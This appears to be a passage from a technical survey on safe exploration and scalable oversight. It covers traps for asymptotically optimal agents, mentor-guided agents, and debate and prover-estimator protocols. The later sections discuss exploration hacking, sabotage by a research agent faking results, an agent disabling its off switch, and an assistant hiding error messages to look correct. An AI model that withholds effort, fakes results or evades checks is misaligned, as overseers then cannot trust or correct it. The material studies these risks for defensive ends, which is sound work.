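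The paper's own method trains a neural network to predict the blueprint and the person's next action, then uses those predictions to search ahead. The assistant built about 26% of each house and cut a simulated person's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. When a participant broke one misplaced block, the assistant often broke the others like it.

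There, a person's correction served as evidence, as the theory intends, but the conditions were favourable. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, and the simulated person was based partly on recordings of five real players. Even so, the goal predictor tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, and Laidlaw and colleagues had to add a penalty to limit this. The experiments measured helpfulness and did not include a shutdown decision.

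*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms, with guarantees, for a person and an assistant who learn while they play. It measures regret against a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best joint strategy would have earned, so if $\alpha$ were one half, a pair could have zero regret forever while earning half of what was possible.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would know the task. But the hidden tasks would come from a written list, so a real user who wants something not on the list would be like the person in Milli's work whose preferences depend on a feature missing from the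 robot's model.

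## Optimal in the limit, after mistakes that cannot be undone

In the bandit experiments, a robot could try every arm and lose only a few rounds' reward. Other mistakes are permanent. A car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards, and an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't get it back. A trap is a state from which an agent can no longer reach better states. An agent in a trap can still satisfy asymptotic optimality, the main asymptotic guarantee for agents in unknown environments.

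### Optimal from the present position

Before step $t$, an agent has a history $h_{<t}$ of its actions, observations and rewards, and its policy $\pi$ chooses the next action from that history. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. In an environment $\nu$, the value of the policy is the expected discounted reward from then on,

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\;\Big|\;h_{<t}\Big],$$

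where the factor $1-\gamma$ makes a reward of 1 forever worth exactly 1. Let $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy could get from the same history. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\big]=0.$$

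It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average gap goes to zero:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\big]=0.$$

In random environments, these limits must hold with probability one. Suppose one slot machine pays out two thirds of the time and another pays out one third of the time. An agent that learns which is better, but still plays the worse machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on forever, is weakly but not strongly optimal.

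Both definitions measure the gap from the agent's present history, including any mistakes in it. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, the other to a room that gives 0 forever, and neither room has an exit. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. If the agent picks the wrong door, every policy has value 0 from then on, so the gap is zero and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out themselves and thought it unavoidable for learning algorithms in worlds with traps. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, recommends taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt" for this reason.

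Regret against the best policy from the start does count the mistake. Over 1,000 steps, the agent in the wrong room has a regret of 999. A learner has sublinear regret if its average regret per step goes to zero as the number of steps grows. This is a sensible target when a few bad decisions do little damage, but no learner can guarantee it when there are traps. If the agent doesn't know which door is which, then however it chooses, it will pick the wrong one with probability at least one half under some arrangement of the doors. Its expected regret over 1,000 steps is then at least 499.5. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that sublinear regret is therefore impossible even with a finite set of possible environments, unless the learner has further assumptions or help.

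Most regret theorems assume that the agent cannot be permanently trapped. Some require an ergodic environment, in which some policy can get from any state to any other with probability one. Others reset the agent to a starting state after each episode. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that sublinear regret is possible in general environments if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Some papers define regret by comparing the agent with a reference policy on the agent's own sequence of states, but Plaut and colleagues note that this definition also counts a trapped agent as successful.

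### Why an agent that tries everything meets disaster

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that asymptotic optimality leads agents into traps. The result applies to agents that must be asymptotically optimal in every environment a computer program could simulate, including random ones.

The theorem assumes that, with probability one, the agent's value in the true environment never gets arbitrarily close to 1. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it can't settle into near-maximal reward forever. If it could, it would have nothing better to look for and could stop exploring.

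The main step is the "Try Everything" lemma. If a program can recognise a situation and that situation comes up infinitely often, then a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, respond to it infinitely often with any given computable course of action of fixed length.

In the proof for a single action, suppose the agent finds itself in front of a lever infinitely often but pulls it only three times. A second environment matches the true one until the fourth pull, then gives reward 1 at every step forever. Since the agent never makes that pull, it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both environments. Its value in the second environment therefore equals its value in the true one, which No Heaven keeps below 1. But in the second environment, pulling the lever would be worth 1 each time the agent stands in front of it. If the agent's value stays at 0.8,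 the gap is 0.2 every time. The second environment is computable, so this gap must close if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The agent must therefore pull the lever a fourth time, and the same reasoning applies to every later pull.

The result extends to longer courses of action by induction. If the agent carries out the first nine steps of a ten-step plan infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step from a possible paradise, so by the same argument it must keep taking the tenth step.

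The theorem then concerns any event that a history of interaction could record. The event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps coming up in which a fixed course of action would cause the event with a probability of at least some $\varepsilon>0$. By the lemma, the agent follows that course of action infinitely often. After $n$ separate attempts, the probability that the event still hasn't happened is at most

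$$(1-\varepsilon)^n,$$

which goes to zero. So, with probability one, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000. It can't protect itself by learning that the action is dangerous, because to be optimal in the limit it must keep allowing for the possibility that the next attempt brings high reward forever. The same reasoning applies if the risk is that the agent disables its off switch.

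The other possibility, that destruction becomes inaccessible, can be harmless. For example, no sequence of moves lets a chess program wreck the computer it runs on. But an autopilot that can no longer crash the plane, whatever it does with the controls, is no longer flying it. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe an advanced agent that can't reach its own destruction as incapacitated. A developer who permanently removes dangerous controls likewise gives up some of the agent's capability, but does so deliberately to prevent destruction.

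The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. The event either happens or becomes inaccessible from any situation that makes up a positive share of the agent's time.

The theorem is itself asymptotic, so it does not specify when the disaster will happen. If the agent made its $n$th attempt at step $2^n$, it would need a trillion steps to make 40 attempts, and its chance of surviving them would be 96%. But the first attempt could also come on the first day. The theorem does imply that such an agent never learns to avoid a dangerous action for good.

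### Agents that keep exploring, and one that stops

Several agents meet the definitions. Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from the agent's posterior, acts as if it were the true one for a while, and then draws again, for longer and longer periods. The posterior probability of the true environment never goes to zero, so the agent draws it infinitely often. If a false hypothesis predicts something better, the agent draws it, tests it and refutes it. Another agent, BayesExp, explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which shrinks over time. Its prior contains only finite uncertainty, so it explores less and less often. Both are weakly asymptotically optimal, BayesExp only if its planning horizon doesn't grow too fast.

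Simpler exploration methods can miss rare opportunities. Suppose an agent explores at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, and an opportunity is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of explorations at those steps is $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=1$, so the agent will probably try the opportunity at most once.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, under any computable discounting. Their proof is an early version of the lever argument. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. Now suppose a second environment is the same, except that one such run of "down" leads to a reward of 1 forever. The policy never finds this out, so it keeps falling at least 0.25 short of the optimal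 value.

The agent Inq avoids this problem by exploring at random, with a probability at each step that depends on how much it expects to learn. That probability goes to zero, which is enough for Inq's value to approach the best attainable, so Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal with ordinary discounting. It can still explore infinitely often, because the small probabilities can add up without limit. Cohen and colleagues show that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all satisfy the Try Everything lemma, even without the No Heaven assumption, so all three end in destruction or incapacity.

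AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by a prior like Solomonoff's. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI has no separate rule for exploration and explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward. Hutter conjectured that it was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that it eventually stops exploring and that the conjecture is false. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that AIXI doesn't converge to acting optimally if its universal prior is a bad one, and that adding Thompson sampling can fix this.

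Cohen and colleagues illustrate the stopping with a small Bayesian agent that has two actions. Action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 either pays 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or never pays. The agent gives "never" a prior probability of 50% and each step $i=0,1,2,\dots$ a probability of $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$. The discount factor is 0.9.

At step 0, there is a 25% chance that action 1 already pays. If the agent tries it once and goes back to action 0 after a failure, the expected value is

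$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875,$$

which is better than the 0.5 from never trying. Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every $i$ up to 100, and the probability of "never" rises to $102/103$, or 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times1=0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5. The agent goes back to action 0, which tells it nothing about action 1, so its beliefs stay where they are and it never tries again. If action 1 starts paying at step 200, the agent earns 0.5 forever when it could have had 1. It isn't asymptotically optimal, because asymptotic optimality demands success in the 1% of cases that the agent has sensibly given up on.

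Cohen and colleagues regard AIXI's restraint as reasonable in light of their theorem. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. But this restraint is only as good as AIXI's prior, and AIXI will walk into a trap if it thinks the trap is probably a treasure.

Recent work has extended such guarantees to more kinds of agents without making the agents safer. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) introduce AIQI, an agent that predicts its own future reward for each action without modelling its environment. It picks the action with the highest prediction, but with a fixed probability $\tau$ it picks one at random instead. They prove that, with suitable settings, its value eventually stays within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable. The proof requires the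 agent's set of possible predictors to include the correct one. This is demanding because the correct predictions depend on the agent's own behaviour.

AIQI's random exploration alone can destroy it. Suppose $\tau$ is 1% and one of ten available actions is always fatal. Exploration then leads the agent to take that action with probability 0.1% at every step, so its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is at most 37%. Its guarantee still holds afterwards, because every policy does equally well once the agent can no longer act.

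### Leaving the exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose a different agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor who is trustworthy but not necessarily expert. At each step, Mentee either takes the action that maximises expected reward under its current beliefs or lets the mentor choose. The probability of deferring grows with how much Mentee expects to learn by watching the mentor over various numbers of steps.

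Mentee's probability of deferring provably goes to zero, and in the limit it does at least as well as the mentor. Because its prior has finite entropy, Mentee can gain only a finite amount of information, but it would gain an infinite amount if its chance of deferring exceeded some fixed level infinitely often. Once Mentee has nothing more to learn from watching the mentor, it accurately predicts what would happen under the mentor's policy. Its predictions about its own policy also become accurate, because it sees the results. It then picks whichever policy it predicts will do better. The proof requires a bounded planning horizon and assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the hypotheses Mentee considers.

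However, the comparison again starts from Mentee's current history. If Mentee enters a trap while acting on its own beliefs, the mentor would do equally badly from there, so the guarantee still holds. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe and that poor generalisation could still destroy the agent when it is not exploring.

Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with reward dispensers and with traps that deduct 30 reward per step forever. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and three other agents, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The test favoured Mentee because few real supervisors know where every trap is.

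Pessimistic agents, which Cohen and Hutter proposed in 2020, also have a mentor, but when they act alone they plan for the worst case among the models of the world that remain plausible, much as the plausible-set guardrail did with its estimates of harm. Suppose a familiar lever gives a reward of 0.5, while an untried one gives 1 with probability 99% and otherwise leads to a trap. An agent that averages over its beliefs pulls the new lever, which has an expected value of 0.99. A pessimistic agent that still finds the trap plausible values the new lever at 0 and leaves it alone until the mentor pulls it and shows that it is safe. Plaut and colleagues note that the reward guarantees for both pessimistic agents and Mentee take the agent's earlier errors as given.

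Kosoy's delegative agent has a guarantee that covers its behavior from the start. It faces one of a finite number of environments, each with a finite number of states, and can hand over any decision to an advisor. According to Cohen and colleagues, it takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the advisor take that action there. Plaut and colleagues write that the advisor must never take an unsafe action and must have some chance of taking the best one. Under these conditions, the agent's average regret goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1, even if the advisor usually performs poorly.

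How much the agent has to watch depends heavily on the number of states. If the advisor takes the best action in a certain state 1% of the time, the agent has to watch about 300 decisions in that state to have a 95% chance of seeing that action at least once. This is feasible in a small grid, but not for a driver or a medical system that never meets exactly the same situation twice.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

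Two papers from the University of California, Berkeley, do not assume a finite set of states. In Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The aim is for both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to go to zero as the planned number of steps $T$ grows.

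They first prove that this is impossible in general. Any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps has a worst-case regret that approaches 1, so in the worst case it almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided. For example, suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, and split that range into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, while the other is safe at the edges but carries a 0.005% risk of catastrophe in the middle. The safe action varies at random from section to section, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others.

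If the agent runs for a million steps and asks at most 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and picks the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action carries an average 0.0025% risk of catastrophe, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000. An agent that asked 100,000 questions would learn the right action in most of these sections, but an adversary who knew it would ask that many could use more sections. The bad world depends on the number of steps and questions, just as it depended on the number of labels in Devroye's first result.

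The possibility result adds two assumptions. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn by standard measures of complexity. And the mentor's advice must carry over to similar situations. If $x$ and $x'$ are two situations and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

where $\mu$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and $L$ is a constant. If a mentor's advice is right for a patient with a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably nearly right for one with a 3.1 mm spot.

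The agent uses a standard learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do, which limits how many mistakes it makes. Before acting on a prediction, it checks whether the mentor has chosen that action in a nearby situation. If not, it asks the mentor. Every mistake it makes without asking is therefore close to a case in which the same action was right, which limits how much regret the mistake adds. Total regret is at most the number of mistakes multiplied by the most regret one mistake can add. This bound shrinks as $T$ grows because the agent is given $T$ in advance and is stricter about what counts as nearby when $T$ is larger.

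In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended this to environments in which actions affect later states. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and follows a separate path, so an agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven has a regret of $T-1$. The regret splits into two parts: how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, and how much worse its actions are than the mentor's would have been in the same states. Both parts are small if the agent avoids catastrophe reliably enough. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as

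$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

The paper says this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without resets. The agent only has to do as well as the mentor, who may not be very good.

The exponent is less than 1, so the share of steps with a question goes to zero, but this can be extremely slow. The table sets the constants in the bound to 1.

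| Numbers describing a situation | Steps until the bound allows one question per 10 steps | Steps until it allows one per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 2 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| 10 | $10^{22}$ | $10^{44}$ |

The safety bound is also weak at ordinary scales. If each situation is described by $n = 2$ numbers and the other constants are set to 1, the bound on total damage after a million steps is above 1, which is uninformative. It falls below 5% at about $10^{17}$ steps. These are worst-case upper limits, and an agent may do much better. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" for large $n$, and suggest that examples recorded before deployment could improve them considerably.

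A more basic difficulty is that the agent needs a perfect measure of the distance between situations, one under which advice carries over between nearby situations. Two files may have almost the same name even though one is a backup and the other is the only copy. An agent that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one won't ask for advice. Plaut and colleagues compare needing such a measure to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

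### Narrower priors and simulators

The curiosity theorem covers agents that must succeed in every computable environment, even an absurd one in which the fourth pull of a lever brings eternal reward. Nobody needs such an agent, because no sensible developer would want a system to risk destruction to rule out that environment. The theorem is therefore a reason to give up asymptotic optimality as a goal, not a forecast about real systems.

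The proof of the lemma fails with a narrower set of hypotheses because the set no longer contains the mimicking environment. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, study agents that assume the most favourable hypothesis still consistent with the evidence. For any finite set of deterministic environments, such an agent eventually acts optimally. It can't test forever, because each refuted hypothesis leaves fewer to test.

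But a single test can be enough to trap an agent, as in the Heaven or Hell problem. There are only two hypotheses, and under each of them one door leads to a reward of 1 forever. The optimistic agent has no reason to wait, so it walks through a door at once. If the doors are arranged at random, it has a 50% chance of ending up in Hell, where it is still asymptotically optimal. A narrow set of hypotheses helps an agent avoid a trap only if the set correctly identifies where the trap is. A developer who leaves the true environment out of the set also loses the guarantee of asymptotic optimality.

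Another option is to let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator or a laboratory, where someone can always reset it. The ergodicity assumption is then true by design. Plaut, Zhu and Russell reply that sufficiently general agents will still meet situations in deployment that their training didn't include. Suppose one step in a thousand is new to the agent, and it does something irreversible on 1% of those steps. The risk per step is one in 100,000, so the chance of getting through 100,000 steps without doing anything irreversible is 37%. If the agent recognised each new situation and asked for help, it would ask about 100 questions over those steps. Training in a simulator reduces the number of questions, but the agent still needs someone to answer them.

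Robots that train in the physical world without resets face traps from the start. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) proposes a Reversibility Shield for them, which works without a mentor. A learned function estimates the probability that the robot can return to its starting states after an action, with a discount for slow returns. The robot carries out its chosen action only if this score is above a threshold. The discount makes the score ambiguous. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain return that takes 100 steps scores about 0.37, the same as an immediate return that works 37% of the time. The estimates also depend on an oracle that labels the states with no way back, and an agent in an unknown environment lacks this information.

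Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to bringing up children. Parents arrange a child's surroundings so that most mistakes are recoverable, and the child might break an arm but not a neck. By the time the parents step back, the child should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try. A simulator could prepare an agent in the same way if it taught the agent which actions to avoid. An agent that learned only that mistakes don't matter, because a reset always follows, would be worse prepared for a world without resets.

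## Oversight schemes that are honest at equilibrium

An agent that asks for help needs a mentor who knows the right answer, and for some work there is no such person. Nobody can reliably check a very long program by reading it, or a proof in a branch of mathematics they have never studied. If a developer rewards whatever looks right to the evaluator, the system learns to produce work that looks right, as the assistant that hid its error messages did. Scalable oversight schemes try to extend what people can judge by having AI systems check each other's work. The main theorems about these schemes describe equilibrium, so they apply to players that training has already made about as good as they can be at the game.

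Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the best-studied of these schemes in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. For example, when asked for the best holiday destination, one system, Alice, says Alaska and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one of an enormous number of relevant lines of argument, but each debater has a reason to pick the one that matters most.

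The debate proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium. They call the claim empirical and support it with an analogy from complexity theory.

### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ and asked which questions a debate could settle. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

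Working alone, $H$ can answer the questions in the class called P. If one system may supply evidence $x$ for $H$ to check, the class grows to NP, which includes puzzles like sudoku whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If Bob may reply with $y$, Alice wins exactly when some statement of hers convinces $H$ whatever Bob says. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every":

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\;H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots).$$

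By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE (the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes) has this form for a suitable $H$ and a polynomial number of turns. A polynomial-time judge can therefore decide any of these problems under optimal play.

Counting primes shows how this works. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. Asked to split her count between the two halves, she says there are four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second half, which has only two. Alice then claims two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the range from 9 to 12. She splits that into one prime in 9–10 and one in 11–12. Bob challenges 9–10, so Alice has to say that either 9 or 10 is prime. The judge checks the number she names, and she loses. For the primes up to a billion, the same debate takes 30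 rounds and still needs only one check. If Alice's first count is right, she can split it correctly in every round, leaving Bob no false count to challenge.

But Bob had to know how many primes each half contains. The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, as does a 2020 extension by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano in which debaters can cross-examine each other. Real debaters have limited computing power, so the equilibrium can be dishonest.

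### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020 after it came up in experiments. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is a flaw somewhere, but neither can find it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the obfuscated arguments problem with a number that is the product of two very large secret primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is so hard that RSA encryption relies on the difficulty. One debater, Alice, claims that the number is prime. She splits the range from 2 up to its square root into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of the ten claims is false, but her opponent, Bob, can't tell which, so he picks one at random and Alice splits that part again. After six rounds, he has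 a one-in-a-million chance of having followed the factor, so Alice wins almost every debate with a false answer. In this case the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test too, but in general a debater may know that an answer is wrong for reasons the judge can't check.

One remedy is to make the debaters write everything down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires that the honest debater be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Suppose a careful procedure that consults human judgement along the way would settle the question in $T$ steps using memory $S$. In the paper's protocol, the debaters need about $T\log T$ steps, the judge needs about $S\log T$, and the number of questions to real people stays constant however large $T$ is. For example, people would read a fixed number of sentences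 to check a long contract.

The debaters must be able to produce the whole argument in a form that people could have checked. For a piece of software, this means documenting how and why every part works. AI systems often reach correct answers through learned patterns, and a full argument for such an answer may be very long or may not exist. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) keeps the recursion but removes the second debater, studying single-prover protocols for the same type of computation.

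### Asking for probabilities

The 2025 paper keeps the recursion but changes Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each claim is to be true. A debate in this prover-estimator protocol goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability for each possible answer. Alice earns more if Bob agrees with her.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for her claim was too high or too low, and splits the claim into subclaims.
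3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of the subclaims being true or false. Alice gains if these imply a change in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with higher rewards. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

In the factoring example, Bob runs the quick test and gives "prime" a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each is 90% likely to be true. This is consistent with his first answer, and Alice earns nothing. After six rounds, he gives the remaining claim a probability of 99.9999%. If Alice says this is too low, she gains 0.000001 in all but one debate in a million and loses 0.999999 in that one, so her average gain is zero. She could gain on average only if she knew where the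 factor is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob exists whatever Alice does. They start with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever Alice's behaviour reveals an average gap of at least $\delta$ between his probabilities and the truth, they shift his probabilities in the direction she revealed. A standard bound for this kind of step-by-step correction limits the average gap over $N$ shifts to at most $3\sqrt{m/N}$, where $m$ is the number of combinations. Since every gap was at least $\delta$, there can be at most $9m/\delta^2$ shifts. With three subclaims and $\delta=0.1$, that is 7,200. The resulting Bob needs only a polynomial factor more computation than Alice. However, each shift requires the true answers, so nobody could carry out the construction, and the proof doesn't show that training will find such a Bob.

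An honest Alice also needs protection from a dishonest Bob, who could be badly wrong about a claim while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim. The paper therefore requires arguments to be stable. An argument is stable with constant $c$ ($\rho$ in the paper) if, whenever each subclaim is misjudged with probability at most $t$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $ct$. Suppose 20 of 30 studies find that a drug works. Overturning the majority requires overturning at least five of the 20. The expected number overturned is at most $20t$, so by Markov's inequality the chance of five or more is at most $4t$, and $c=4$. In a proof with 30 necessary steps, an error in any one step invalidates the proof, so $c=30$.

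If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim, she can earn an average of at least $1/c^{\,d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels. The equilibrium result follows from this bound. Alice moves first, Bob responds to her strategy, and at equilibrium neither can gain more than $\alpha$ by changing strategy. Suppose Alice answers a share $\gamma$ of questions wrongly.

- Bob has a response that limits her average payoff to $(1-\gamma)/c^{\,d+1}+\eta$, where $\eta$ shrinks as he uses more computation. In equilibrium, she therefore gets at most $\alpha$ more than that.
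- By switching to honest play, she would get at least $(1-2\varepsilon)/c^{\,d+1}$, if she lacks a stable argument that she can defend only on a tiny share of questions.
- Switching can't gain her more than $\alpha$, so $\gamma\le2\varepsilon+(\eta+2\alpha)c^{\,d+1}$.

If $\eta$ equals $\varepsilon/c^{\,d+1}$ and $\alpha$ is smaller than that, she is wrong on fewer than $5\varepsilon$ of the questions.

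Unlike a consistency theorem, this result specifies how close to the limit is close enough, but the threshold is strict. With $c=2$, five levels and $\varepsilon=1\%$, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.00016 on a scale from −1 to 1. With $c=3$ and ten levels, it has to be below 0.00000006. The bound on Bob's computation grows with the square of $c^{\,d+1}$, while a full argument with $q$ subclaims per step has $q^d$ end points. For deep arguments, the bound therefore improves on writing out the full argument only if $c$ is below $\sqrt q$. This is plausible when a conclusion rests on many independent pieces of evidence, but step-by-step proofs don't meet the condition.

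The protocol rejects a true answer if Alice has no stable argument for it. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful, but Bob can still beat false arguments. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the current co-authors found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 version.

Amplification is a second scheme defined by its limit. In the version that *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes, developers automate a person's judgement and then amplify it. The person splits a question into parts, copies of a model answer the parts, and the developers train the next model to imitate the combined result. Repeating this forever without error would give the answer that a huge tree of people would reach if each did a small piece of the work. In practice, errors add up. If each question splits in two, ten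 levels contain 1,023 small tasks. If the model has an independent 0.1% chance of failing each task, and any failure spoils the result, the answer is wrong 64% of the time. Amplification is also vulnerable to obfuscated arguments.

### The case for asymptotic guarantees

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds its research plan around such asymptotic guarantees and wants to combine them with evidence that training converges.

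It argues that the alternatives to a theorem about training are weaker or out of reach. If 3,000 independent tests turn up no failures, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1% on questions like those tested. But this is little evidence about a more capable successor, and none about a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Full formal verification would avoid both problems, but the team thinks it may be too hard. Verifying honesty would also require a mathematical definition of honesty for every question people might ask. A theorem about training avoids analysing the network because it concerns which behaviour the rewards favour.

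Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what such an argument would need. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. Debate training is supposed to make the agent honest, which here means giving correct answers. The argument has four claims:

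1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a share $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate doesn't drift above a slightly larger share $\varepsilon$.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with an error rate of $\varepsilon$.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make the argument strongly with current techniques. For now, the argument is useful because it separates the parts that have proofs from the parts people only hope are true.

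### Whether training reached the equilibrium

The proven part of the first claim is that a suitable pair of players exists, with Bob needing only polynomially more computation than Alice. There are also fast algorithms for games small enough to list every strategy in a table, with running times proportional to the size of the table. Debates are far too large for this, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{470}$ possible statements of 100 words.

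A developer can measure whether rewards have stopped rising, which is evidence of a local equilibrium, where neither model can increase its reward by making a small change. Suppose Alice wins 50% of her debates with vague answers. She would win 60% with precise answers, but only 45% while she was still making mistakes in learning to give them. Training that moves in small steps can leave her with vague answers because the first steps toward precision lower her win rate. The developer would then see rewards level off, just as they would at a global equilibrium, where no change of any size would help either model. No theorem guarantees that training a neural network reaches the global equilibrium or establishes how long that would take.

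Buhl and colleagues think the most important way to end up in the wrong equilibrium is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids high-scoring strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. If a model uses its best counterargument once in a billion debates, there is a 99.9% chance that a run of a million debates never contains it. The reward curve then flattens as it would at a real equilibrium. The sketch therefore calls for "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One idea is to sample many answers from a trusted model and use the best to estimate what the trained model should have found. Another is to look for signs of unexplored rewards in the network's internals. They say they don't yet know how to get robust guarantees.

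In the prover-estimator protocol, Alice's average payoff can serve as a check on her answers only if Bob is responding about as well as he can. In that case, it falls below a known threshold when she can't back up her answers. If he holds back, her payoff can be high while her answers are wrong.

### Whether the equilibrium rewards the truth

The second claim compares debate with an ideal procedure that is impractical to run, in which someone writes out every argument and counterargument and a judge rules on each line. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that equilibrium play approximates this procedure under their theorem's assumptions. Nobody has proved that the ideal procedure gives true answers.

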